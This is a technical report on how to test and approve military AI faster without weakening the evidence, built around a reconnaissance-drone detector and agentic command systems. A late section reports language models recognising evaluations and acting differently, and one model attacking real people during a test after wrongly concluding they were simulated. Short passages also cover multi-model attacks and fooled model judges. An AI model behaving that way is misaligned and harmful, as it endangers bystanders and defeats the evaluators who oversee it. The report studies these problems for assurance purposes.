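# Verifying and validating military AI faster, with less effort and to a higher standard: methods, evidence and limits

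## What is tested, who tests it, and what faster, lighter and better mean

Engineers check new military equipment in two ways before armed forces rely on it. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Validation is checking that the system does what its users need in real use. A system can pass verification but fail validation if whoever wrote the specification misjudged the need, or if the need changed during development. Both checks rely on test and evaluation, which means collecting evidence about a system's behaviour and judging it against stated criteria.

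Much of the military AI now in development contains a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules written by programmers. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) from the US Department of Defense, which recent documents also call the Department of War, acknowledges that testers can no longer test many AI components comprehensively and that frequent changes to the systems make testing harder still. Programmes nonetheless want to finish testing sooner, with less work and, if possible, to a higher standard. "Faster, lighter and better" describes that aim. No standard or method goes by the name, so anyone who claims to have achieved it has to say which quantity improved, and for which part of which system.

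### A vehicle detector on a reconnaissance drone

In an invented example, a small reconnaissance drone flies along a road with its camera pointing down. Software on board draws a box around each vehicle in the picture and sends the picture to an operator on the ground, who decides what to report to headquarters. The software that draws the boxes is a learned component. Its developers collected thousands of aerial images in which people had marked the vehicles, and trained the software until its boxes matched the human ones.

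The specification requires the detector to find at least 95 of every 100 vehicles that come into view and to draw no more than five false boxes per hour of flight. It also lists the conditions in which those figures must hold: daylight, a height of 200 to 500 metres, roads and open farmland. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain.

To verify the detector, testers run it on marked images that the developers kept out of training, and count the hits and the false boxes. Suppose it finds 97 in 100 vehicles and passes. To validate it, a reconnaissance unit takes the drone on an exercise. The opposing force parks under trees and moves half its trucks at dusk. The radio link drops frames. The operator has seen several boxes around hay balers that day and now mostly ignores the boxes. The unit misses the column even though the detector still meets its specification.

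Several of those failures lie outside the detector, so it matters what a test result covers. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, sorts AI into "elements", "independent systems" and "joint cognitive systems". An element is an algorithm inside something larger, and the study's examples include target detection. An independent system combines one or more elements with other parts, such as a user interface, to do a defined job. A joint cognitive system includes the human, because neither the person nor the machine could do the task alone. Roughly, the drone's detector is an element, the aircraft with its camera, radio and screen is an independent system, and the aircraft together with its operator is a joint cognitive system.

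Testers can examine an element largely in isolation, though a neural network has weaknesses that a route planner lacks. The National Academies committee regarded the combination with a human as the hardest case, because small mismatches between what the person and the computer can do are difficult to anticipate or simulate. A detection rate measured on still images therefore doesn't show how the system will perform when frames drop or the operator is inattentive. It also doesn't show how much a mistake matters. The committee pointed out that a wrong label on an object is a trivial error until somebody bases a targeting decision on it.

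### Who does the testing, and what each result decides

In the United States, verification and validation correspond roughly to two kinds of testing. Developmental testing takes place during design and building, to find faults and check specifications. Operational testing takes place with real users under realistic conditions, to judge whether the system works for its mission. The *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), by a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, matches developmental testing to verification and operational testing to validation. The match is loose because operational testers also measure whether a system reaches its key performance parameters, as the National Academies committee noted, and that is partly a check against the specification.

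Contractors and government testers share developmental testing, while the government alone conducts operational testing, according to the definitions in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress. The programme office, which manages the purchase, writes the master test plan. The plan sets out the thresholds the system must reach, the criteria for judging it and the decisions that depend on the results.

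| Who tests | What they do with the drone | What the result decides |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Runs each new version of the detector on marked images kept out of training | Whether to retrain the detector or offer it to the government |
| Programme office and service test centre | Fly the drone over a range where they know the position of every vehicle | Whether the design meets its specification and production can begin |
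| Independent operational test body | Gives production drones to an ordinary unit and sets an opposing force against it | Whether to produce in quantity and send the drone to units |

In a large programme, the decision to begin production is called Milestone C, and it takes into account both developmental and early operational test results. The main operational test comes afterwards, on production models or close equivalents. An aircraft that fails it goes back to developmental testing, and one that fails developmental testing goes back to the designers. A cheap drone would more likely be bought through a quicker route, such as the one for urgent needs, which allows two years at most. Officials tailor the procedures on such routes, but the two kinds of testing keep the same purposes.

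Each military service has its own operational test organisation, independent of the programmes it judges. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon office established in 1983, oversees these organisations, approves the operational test plans of major programmes and reports on the results to Congress. Schmidt and Guertin, the last two directors before the Pentagon cut the office back in 2025, defend this arrangement in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025). They argue that a polished demonstration or a favourable contractor's report can make a weapon look ready, and that independent testers have repeatedly found critical flaws that others missed. They are defending their own former office, but their basic point is hard to dispute, because a contractor with a delivery date has less reason to look for problems.

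### Why programmes want answers sooner

In June 2025, auditors at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 79 major weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. Programme managers often blame delays on problems found in testing. The auditors mostly disagree. They call testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it reveals deficiencies hidden by the optimistic assumptions that programmes start from. If the auditors are right, cutting a test leaves the deficiency in place and delays its discovery. Faster testing shortens a programme only if the programme was waiting for the test.

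Congress asked the Defense Science Board to find ways of making testing quicker and more efficient, and its task force found that some delays come from how the Defense Department organises tests. The contractor, the developmental testers and the operational testers often work one after another, and knowledge is lost at each hand-off. Years can pass between when officials fix the requirements and when operational testers judge the system, and by then the enemy's equipment has changed. The task force recommended planning the tests together, so that one event serves several purposes, and continuing to collect evidence once the system is in training and operations. For example, a single day of drone flights could serve both developmental and operational testers if ordinary soldiers operated the aircraft while the range crew logged every vehicle's true position.

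How fast testing must be depends on how fast the world around the system changes. The task force compared three AI applications. A program that recognises major combat vehicles seldom needs an update because the vehicles and sensors rarely change, and the task force judged existing test processes, in which human testers work through each version, generally adequate for it. Equipment for suppressing roadside bombs faces an adversary who adapts within days or hours, so automated tests have to do most of the testing while a tester reviews the overall results. An electronic-warfare system that adjusts to enemy signals in real time leaves no time for human involvement, so testers must check the limits on its inputs and outputs beforehand. The drone's detector is like the combat-vehicle recogniser until the opposing force starts using a new kind of camouflage net, after which it is more like the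 bomb-suppression equipment.

Kessel Run, a US Air Force programme that writes software for air operations centres, told the task force that it delivered software on average once a week as a programme and once every 3.3 hours across all its applications. About eight hours passed between the commitment to write a piece of code and its use in live operation. Staff routinely accepted the risk of releasing software before developmental and operational testers had formally finished, and fixed the bugs that users then reported. This software was not safety-critical, and the task force recommended that programmes separate functions of this kind from safety-critical ones, which would still undergo more intensive testing.

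The two former test directors later generalised this in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026), arguing that the Pentagon can now field software-enabled capabilities faster than anyone can objectively assess them. They cite the Navy's update of its Aegis combat software at sea in 2024, and drone contracts that took as little as 110 days from concept to award, compared with 12 to 18 months under older processes. Like the Kessel Run figures, these examples show how fast the department can buy and release things, but they do not measure how long a sound assessment takes. They are therefore better evidence that fielding outpaces assessment than of how large the gap is. Figures on oversight also suggest that assessment is falling behind. The independent test office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year,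 according to audit figures in Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The Pentagon office responsible for overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

Schmidt and Guertin also argue in their 2025 essay that less testing can slow adoption. Commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know, they write, so a drone that reaches a unit early may go unused. They offer no measurements, but the possibility affects how a programme should define speed.

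### Three quantities

Faster, in terms a programme can measure, means less calendar time between when a version is ready for testing and the decision that depends on the result. The tests' running time is only part of that. A bench that runs the drone's test images in an hour instead of a week does not bring the decision forward if the approval board meets once a quarter.

Lighter means using less labour, fewer live trials, less labelled data or fewer documents for each decision. A programme has to count these separately because methods often reduce one by increasing another. A simulator, for example, reduces the number of flights but takes months of modelling. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on how many decisions the simulator will support. A detector that gets a new version every month requires many more decisions than one that never changes.

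Better can mean three things:

- testers find more faults before the system enters service;
- testers estimate its performance with a smaller margin of error;
- the system fails less often in service.

Improving one of these does not always improve the others. Testers who give the detector the hardest images they can find will uncover more faults, but its hit rate on those images is a poor estimate of its hit rate over an ordinary road. Everyone ultimately wants fewer failures in service, but these take the longest to measure and depend on how units use the drone as well as on how well it was tested.

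Making a test faster and lighter can weaken the evidence it produces. Suppose a detector must find at least 95 percent of vehicles, and each flying day brings 100 into view, with each sighting an independent trial typical of real use. In a 16-day test, the detector finds 1,544 of 1,600 vehicles, or 96.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 95.5 to 97.3 percent, which is above the requirement. If the test is cut to four days and the detector finds 386 of 400 vehicles, the rate is still 96.5 percent. The test is faster and lighter, with a quarter of the flying days, but the interval now runs from about 94.2 to 97.9 percent, so the testers can no longer rule out that the detector falls short of the requirement.

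Better evidence can also take longer to get. The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment simulates combat scenarios that would be too expensive or too dangerous to stage on an open range. Schmidt and Guertin regard it as a gold standard, and it gave testers evidence that live flights could not, but it was very late. The programme underestimated the difficulty at first, then abandoned its original design and started again. By the time the simulator was working, the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft, and faults found in operational testing cost more to correct than they would have earlier.

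Cutting tests to save time can also cause delays that cancel out the savings. The Defense Science Board task force looked at recent hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Developers in a hurry had skipped the gradual testing of components and subsystems and gone straight to flights of the complete weapon, and most of those flights failed. The task force directly blamed the compressed test plans, although two other factors contributed. No ground facility fully reproduces the heat of hypersonic flight, and the developers were designing new materials and controls at the same time. The task force wanted developers to return to testing in order to learn, starting with the components.

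## Why learned components do not fit the standards for conventional software

The aviation standard DO-178C sets out a demanding method for checking software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. RTCA, a US standards body, published it in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Civil regulators accept compliance with it as evidence that software is fit to fly, and many military aircraft programmes also use it. A small reconnaissance drone might never have to meet it, but the standard describes what testers of conventional software rely on, and much of that is missing when the software is a trained network.

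### What DO-178C asks for

Engineers first assign each piece of software to a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. They have to provide more evidence for software at levels closer to A.

They then write requirements in layers. High-level requirements describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. Every piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and every requirement must trace forward to code and tests. This tracing exposes unimplemented requirements and code that no requirement covers.

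Testers take both the tests and the expected results from the requirements. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they execute, which is called structural coverage. If some code never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

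Suppose the drone's autopilot, which programmers wrote by hand, must fly the drone home if the radio link is down and either the battery is low or the drone is more than five kilometres from base. The code reads: link down AND (battery low OR far away). The three conditions can combine in eight ways, but MC/DC needs only four tests.

| Test | Link down | Battery low | More than 5 km away | Correct result |
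|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Fly home |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Carry on |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Carry on |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Fly home |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the state of the link, and the result changes, so the link alone can affect the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the battery, and tests 3 and 4 for the distance. A decision with *n* conditions often needs only *n* + 1 tests instead of 2ⁿ, or 11 instead of 1,024 for ten conditions.

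MC/DC therefore already reduces the testing needed, because it justifies skipping most combinations of condition values. That justification depends on testers being able to see the decision in the code.

### Where the method fails for a neural network

The drone's detector is a neural network that takes in a camera picture as a grid of numbers. In a common design, each layer multiplies the numbers by stored weights, adds up the products, sets negative totals to zero and passes the results on. The last layer's numbers give the positions of the boxes. Such a network can have millions of weights, and training determines the value of every one.

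A programme can write the detector's high-level requirements, such as its detection rate, but not the low-level ones, because nobody can define a vehicle seen from above, pixel by pixel, well enough for a programmer to code it. The developers used learning for this reason, and aviation companies do the same. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes functions "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements", and gives perception in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. The training images stand in for the missing specification, but they have gaps. If they include no burnt-out trucks, nothing specifies whether the detector should draw a box around one.

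Tracing fails for the same reason, since no single weight was put there to meet a requirement about trucks. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, has worked on this problem since 2019. Its presentation to US regulators, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrasts software that people design for other people to read and audit with a machine-developed low-level design, which nobody can trace directly to functional needs.

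Structural coverage is still easy to measure, but the tester no longer learns much from it. The network contains hardly any decisions like the one in the autopilot and runs the same multiplications for every picture, so processing a single photograph of an empty field can execute every statement in the detector's code.

Learned components are also harder to repair predictably than conventional software. If the autopilot turns for home at the wrong distance, a programmer finds the line, corrects it, and can work out which other functions use it. If the detector misses trucks under camouflage nets, the developers add pictures of netted trucks and train it again, which can change every weight. Suppose the old version found 97 of 100 test vehicles and the new one finds 98. The new version may find three vehicles that the old one missed but miss two of the original 97, and the list of changed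 weights does not show which two.

Testers also need a test oracle, which is a way to determine the correct output for each test. For the autopilot, the requirement already provides this. For the detector, someone has to mark the vehicles in each picture, so hours of unmarked flight video are of little use for measuring the detection rate. Even with marked pictures, the tester must decide how closely the detector's box has to match the marked one. A common rule divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and counts a hit when the ratio is above one half. A box of exactly the right size that sits a third of a truck's length too far forward scores exactly one half and fails, although an operator could easily see which truck it marked.

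### Neuron coverage as a substitute

Several researchers have tried to define structural coverage using the parts that a network does have. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed measuring coverage of neurons, the units in each layer that produce one number each. A neuron is covered if at least one test pushes its output above a chosen threshold, so tests that activate 900 of 1,000 neurons have 90 percent neuron coverage. This measure can at least distinguish between test sets that have the same code coverage. In the paper's experiments, ten randomly chosen inputs executed all the code of each network but activated only a minority of its neurons. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) later adapted MC/DC to check whether a change in one neuron changes the state of a neuron in the next layer.

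A coverage measure for neural networks is useful only if test sets with higher coverage find more faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) questions whether they do. Much of the early evidence for this link came from adversarial inputs, which are pictures altered slightly to make the network fail. Li, Ma and colleagues suspected that the search for these inputs, rather than higher coverage, explained most of the faults found. In their initial experiments with ordinary inputs, they found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of mistakes it exposed.

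*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested more directly whether aiming for higher neuron coverage produces better tests. The study took existing programs that generate adversarial pictures and added a term rewarding them for activating more neurons. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network towards a narrower range of answers.

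Neuron coverage may still have a minor use. *Correlations Between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared searches that aim for coverage with searches that use the network's gradients, which show what small change to a picture would increase the error most. The gradient searches found more defects, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this on a larger model. But retraining on the gradient search's failures did not fix the failures that the coverage search had found, so the two methods exposed partly different weaknesses. A programme could reasonably use neuron coverage to generate some extra odd pictures, but it has no good grounds for stopping its tests because coverage has reached 95 percent.

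### Checking that the aircraft runs the model that passed

Another part of the conventional method applies better to learned components. Developers train and test a network on large computers, then convert it to run on a small processor in the aircraft. The two versions can give different answers because computers round numbers after each operation, so adding the same figures in a different order can change the last digits. The small processor may also store each number with fewer digits. The programme therefore has to show that results from the first version still hold for the second.

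The obvious approach is to repeat every test on the aircraft's processor. A stricter one is to reproduce the training software's arithmetic bit for bit, but this takes a great deal of work and must be redone when the training software changes. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, proposes an error margin instead.

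Suppose the requirement limits a model's average error to *R*, and the trained model's measured average error is *E*. Let *ε* be the largest difference between the outputs of the trained version and the airborne version on any input. For each input, the airborne version's error is at most the trained version's error plus *ε*. Its average error is therefore at most *E* + *ε*, so it meets the requirement if *ε* is no larger than *R* − *E*.

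Valot and colleagues tried this on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its average error was 0.053 against a limit of 0.07, in the units of the model's output, which left a margin of 0.017. They calculated a margin for each of the eight measures the model had to satisfy and applied the smallest. This was 0.008, from a measure of how much of the variation in the true values the model accounts for.

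They then ran 4,288 test inputs through several airborne versions. On an embedded processor using the usual 32-bit number format, the largest difference was 0.0000007, less than a ten-thousandth of the margin. Some smaller number formats also passed, including a 16-bit floating-point format (0.003) and 14-bit whole numbers (0.002). Twelve-bit whole numbers failed, with a difference of 0.02, as did another 16-bit format that keeps fewer significant digits. A second network, which estimates the loads on a helicopter, also passed on the embedded processor in the 32-bit format. For that network, the paper rejects two formats even though their printed error, 0.01, is below the stated margin of 0.015. Its borderline verdicts therefore need checking before anyone relies on them.

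The method saves work because engineers can compare versions without marked data or knowledge of the original performance measures. The trained model's own output serves as the oracle. The drone programme could run unmarked flight video through both versions of its detector. For a detector, the calculation moves every corner of every box by *ε* in the least favourable direction and counts how many boxes would still score as hits. Valot and colleagues worked out these formulas but applied the method only to the two networks that estimate a quantity.

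The comparison also has limits. The engineers measured the largest difference on test inputs but did not prove that no other input gives a larger one. None of the code generators they considered could handle a key operation in the weight estimator, so they rebuilt that model by hand in another tool. Most importantly, a faithful copy of a poor detector passes. The comparison lets the programme apply evidence from one computer to another, but it provides no new evidence about how the detector handles burnt-out trucks.

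### The aviation standard is still a draft

The joint committee wants to turn methods like this into an accepted process. It set out the gaps in existing standards in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), then began writing a new standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The draft keeps the existing rules for the aircraft and its ordinary software and adds a process for learned components. Developers train and verify a model, then implement it and verify the implementation. An unambiguous written description of the model links the two stages. Developers show that the model performs above set thresholds rather than tracing each piece of the design to a requirement.

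Publication of ED-324 has slipped at least twice. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, once gave a target of 31 December 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE told US regulators that by August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) also invited public comments in August 2025. As of early December 2026, the committee's page still lists ED-324 as a draft, due for publication on 31 December 2026. Supporting guidance and worked examples are targeted for June 2027.

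The first edition will also be narrow. It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only models that learned from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It leaves out information security and human factors. A programme cannot use it for functions above level C, so the draft excludes the levels at which DO-178C requires tests to cover every decision or meet MC/DC, rather than only execute every statement. To use a network for a function on which the aircraft's survival depends, a designer must first arrange the system so that the network's failure is less serious.

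The drone's detector would probably fit within these limits, since a wrong box doesn't make the aircraft crash. But aviation levels reflect danger to the aircraft and the people in and around it. Missing an armoured column doesn't affect flight safety, so the standard would hardly cover that failure.

### Agents weaken more of the assumptions

Military buyers are now interested in agents, which differ from conventional software much more than the detector does. An agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own actions, uses other software as tools and often keeps a memory. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, in which agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

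Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked whether existing methods could fulfil such promises. They collected 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They then examined what each practice assumes about the system under test. They identified eight assumptions and concluded that AI agents weaken all of them.

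| What testers assume | What an agent does |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one test can stand for many | Builds its own sequence of actions, so similar requests can lead to very different results |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Chooses which sources to consult while it runs |
| The connected tools and platforms are known before fielding | Can gain tools and subordinate agents afterwards |
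| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Feeds each step into the next, so small variations build up |
| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Changes its behaviour as its memory fills, with no new software version |
| The objective stays fixed | Reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of a component predict its behaviour in the whole | Takes its inputs from text that other agents generate |
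| An operator can understand it and step in | May act too fast, or too opaquely, for that |

One of their scenarios shows why the first assumption matters. A planning agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and moving the main attack's screening unit an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts outputs by type puts both changes under "reassign one unit" and checks only one. If that is the maintenance unit's move, the tester never examines the dangerous change.

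Richard and colleagues concluded that the public record can't support a broad claim that such a system is acceptable. They list ten narrower claims that they think can be supported if the methods mature, including several about what the agent may do. For example, a programme could claim that an agent is fit for one stated role, such as advising on resupply from four named databases. It could also claim that its tests catch an unsafe sequence of steps even when the final answer looks right, or that a separate check stops high-consequence actions that break a written rule.

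Testing whole sequences requires a judge, and programmes are tempted to use another language model because people are slow. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. They recommend using language-model judges to explore and sort results, but advise against basing any certification on their judgements.

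Other claims concern change over time. Testers can run an agent repeatedly on the same task, from the same starting memory, to measure how much its behaviour normally varies. They can then use that baseline to look for drift once the agent is in service, try to trace the drift to a particular memory or tool, and check that a correction reaches every place the agent stored the mistake. The remaining four claims concern groups of agents: that evidence about single agents has been re-established for the group, and that testers can observe what passes between the agents, trace a failure to its origin, and detect behaviour that no single agent shows. The evidence on groups is discouraging. In one experiment that the review cites, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two models, compared with less than 3 percent from either model alone. A separate analysis of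 ten recent designs for coordinating agents found that in seven of them the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

The review argues from how agents and test methods work and reports no tests of its own. Some of its conclusions don't need testing, such as the point that an agent with a memory changes after certification. But no one has yet publicly measured how much those changes matter on an operational staff. The review also excludes classified work, and it doesn't assess methods for showing that operators can supervise an agent, which it identifies as the largest gap. For a programme in a hurry, it is at least useful as a prompt to ask which narrow claim any fast test of an agent supports.

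### Models that react to being tested

All of this assumes that the system behaves in the test as it would in the field. That is now uncertain for some of the most capable language models, because they can recognise a test. Anthropic looked for this in its model Claude Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity during simulated situations. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the activity indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post that criticises the company's report. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32 and 36 percent. The post objects that Anthropic gives hardly any estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that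 the awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model may try to harm real people during a test, which is a different danger from the usual worry that it will behave well only while it is being watched. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

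One response is to watch a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this may become harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening. A good test score for an agent in a headquarters therefore needs support from evidence gathered in real use. The drone's detector doesn't have this problem because it doesn't reason about its situation.

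### Conventional software escapes full testing too

Testers cannot try every possible input to conventional software either. A routine that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and running them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years. Richard and colleagues accept this and treat choosing tests as a normal part of the discipline.

Coverage does not guarantee correct code either. Suppose the autopilot's programmer had misplaced the brackets and written: (link down AND battery low) OR far away. All four tests in the table would still pass and would still satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code. The drone would then abandon its mission whenever it flew more than five kilometres out, even with a perfect radio link. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) examined five large Java programs and found only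 a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault finding after allowing for the number of tests. Ordinary code coverage, like neuron coverage, is therefore an unreliable guide to how well tests find faults.

Several of these differences are therefore matters of degree. A network has many more possible inputs than the autopilot, but neither can be tested on every possible input. Specifications for conventional software also have gaps. For some conventional programs, such as weather simulations, it is also hard to check whether an output is correct.

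Testers of conventional software can read the code to judge whether untested cases would pass. A tester who has tried the autopilot with the battery at 12 percent can see that 13 percent takes the same path through the code. If the path changes at 20 percent, the tester can see that too and test both sides. Nobody can read the detector's weights in this way. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make a network misclassify it. Mathematical proof can sometimes guarantee that untested cases would pass, but mostly for small networks and narrow properties.

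Conventional software also differs in kind from learned components because an auditor can trace its code to requirements. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. A person had written that behaviour, so an auditor with the source code could have found it and asked which requirement it served. A language model that reacts to tests contains no such passage of code for an auditor to find.

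A document that an agent retrieves can act as an instruction as well as information, so new data can change the rules the agent follows. In an ordinary logistics database, the rules for handling data stay the same as the database fills up.

One advantage of the learned component is that testers can measure a detector's hit rate on a representative test set and, given enough pictures, state a margin of error, whereas DO-178C produces no figure for how often software will fail. But the hit rate is an average over the conditions sampled. It does not provide an equivalent of the autopilot's four tests for eight combinations, so anyone who wants to test the detector less needs another reason to think the skipped cases would have passed.

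## Deciding how much evidence the intended use demands

A programme can justify testing a component less if its failure would do little harm, or if something else would reliably prevent the harm. Engineers use that judgement to assign the component a level of rigour, which sets how much checking it must receive. DO-178C defines such levels for danger to an aircraft. US programmes use MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's system safety standard, for military equipment in general.

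### Harm, control and the checking required

Safety engineers begin with the worst credible result of a failure. MIL-STD-882E has four grades of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A result is catastrophic if it involves any death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. For hardware, engineers then estimate how often the failure will happen. Such estimates are unreliable for new software, so engineers instead judge how much control the software has over the hazard. Severity and control together give an index from 1 to 5.

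| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: it acts and nobody can step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: it acts, but an independent safeguard has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: someone else must complete the action, and independent backups exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: it informs a person's decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
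| No effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1 the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the safety functions in depth. At index 2 it may leave out the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. At index 4 it need only run safety-specific tests. At index 5 it need not do any further safety analysis or testing once safety engineers have confirmed that the software cannot contribute to a mishap.

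The drone's detector could fall into several rows of this table without any change to the detector itself.

| How the unit uses the detector | Control | Index |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst compares the boxes with the full picture and other reports before writing a summary | Influential | 3 |
| An operator must approve each shot, and a separate sensor must confirm the target | Redundant | 2 |
| The weapon attacks whatever the detector has boxed unless the operator cancels in time | Semi-autonomous | 1 |

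The severity is catastrophic in every row, because a commander who acts on a bad summary can also get people killed. The rows differ in how many chances remain to catch the mistake. A programme should therefore count the operator as a check only if the operator can really check the system's output. An operator who has four seconds and sees only the detector's own box is hardly independent of the detector, and a cautious engineer would treat that arrangement as semi-autonomous.

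The specification also has to change with the job. It allows five false boxes per hour, which would only irritate an analyst. But if the drone cues a weapon and the operator correctly rejects 99 of every 100 false boxes, the operator will wrongly approve 0.05 per hour, or one every 20 flight hours. To reduce this to one in 10,000 hours with the same operator, the developers would have to cut false boxes from five per hour to one every 100 hours. They would probably have to cut them further, because the false boxes that a better detector still produces will tend to be the ones that look most like trucks, which the operator is most likely to approve.

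The standard's design and code analyses suit the hand-written autopilot better than the detector. For a learned component, a programme at index 1 or 2 therefore has to put the effort into other work, such as collecting test pictures from more places and seasons, running trials with operators under time pressure, or adding a safeguard that does not depend on the network.

### An assurance case for one claim

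A level of rigour determines how thoroughly a programme should look for evidence, but not whether it has found enough. Many safety engineers judge that with an assurance case, a structured argument linking claims about a system to the evidence for them. For example, the claim that the detector finds at least 95 of every 100 vehicles in daylight, at 200 to 500 metres, over roads and open farmland, rests on five smaller claims.

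| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The test sightings resemble real use | Log of places, weather and vehicle types, compared with the unit's planned flights | Every test flight took place in dry summer weather |
| The detector never trained on the test pictures | Independent testers collected them and kept them from the developer | The developer had photographed the same trucks on the same road |
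| The marked positions are right | Satellite-navigation logs from the vehicles, and a second person's check of a sample | Some parked vehicles carried no logger |
| The result is not luck | 1,544 hits in 1,600 sightings, with an interval of 95.5 to 97.3 percent | Most sightings came from a few convoys, so they were not independent |
| The aircraft runs the model that passed | Comparison of both versions' boxes on flight video | The developer retrained the model afterwards |

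If the testers find that it never rained during their 16 flying days, they know which line of the case has failed. They can fly in the rain, or they can narrow the claim to dry weather and tell the unit. The narrower claim might be enough for an analyst with other sources. For weapon release, the case needs extra lines, for example that operators reject false boxes in the time available, that decoys rarely fool the detector, and that the system withholds boxes when the drone leaves its stated conditions.

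Assurance cases are weakest where an auditor has to judge them. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions with people involved in certifying machinery, describes the method as flexible and cost-efficient because developers can concentrate on what contributes to safety. But the participants struggled to find objective acceptance criteria, which would ideally lead two auditors to the same verdict on the same case. Auditors also need to know both safety engineering and data science, and suppliers may want to hide parts of the argument to protect their designs.

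Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose organising the approval of US military AI around such cases. Several of them work in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads its AI policy. A programme would first describe the system, write its claims and agree who will accept the evidence. It would then assess the system, fix any problems found and check the fixes, repeating this cycle until the responsible people accept the case. After fielding, it would monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear. The framework defines harm to include damage to the mission, so failing to detect an armoured column counts as harm even if nobody is hurt.

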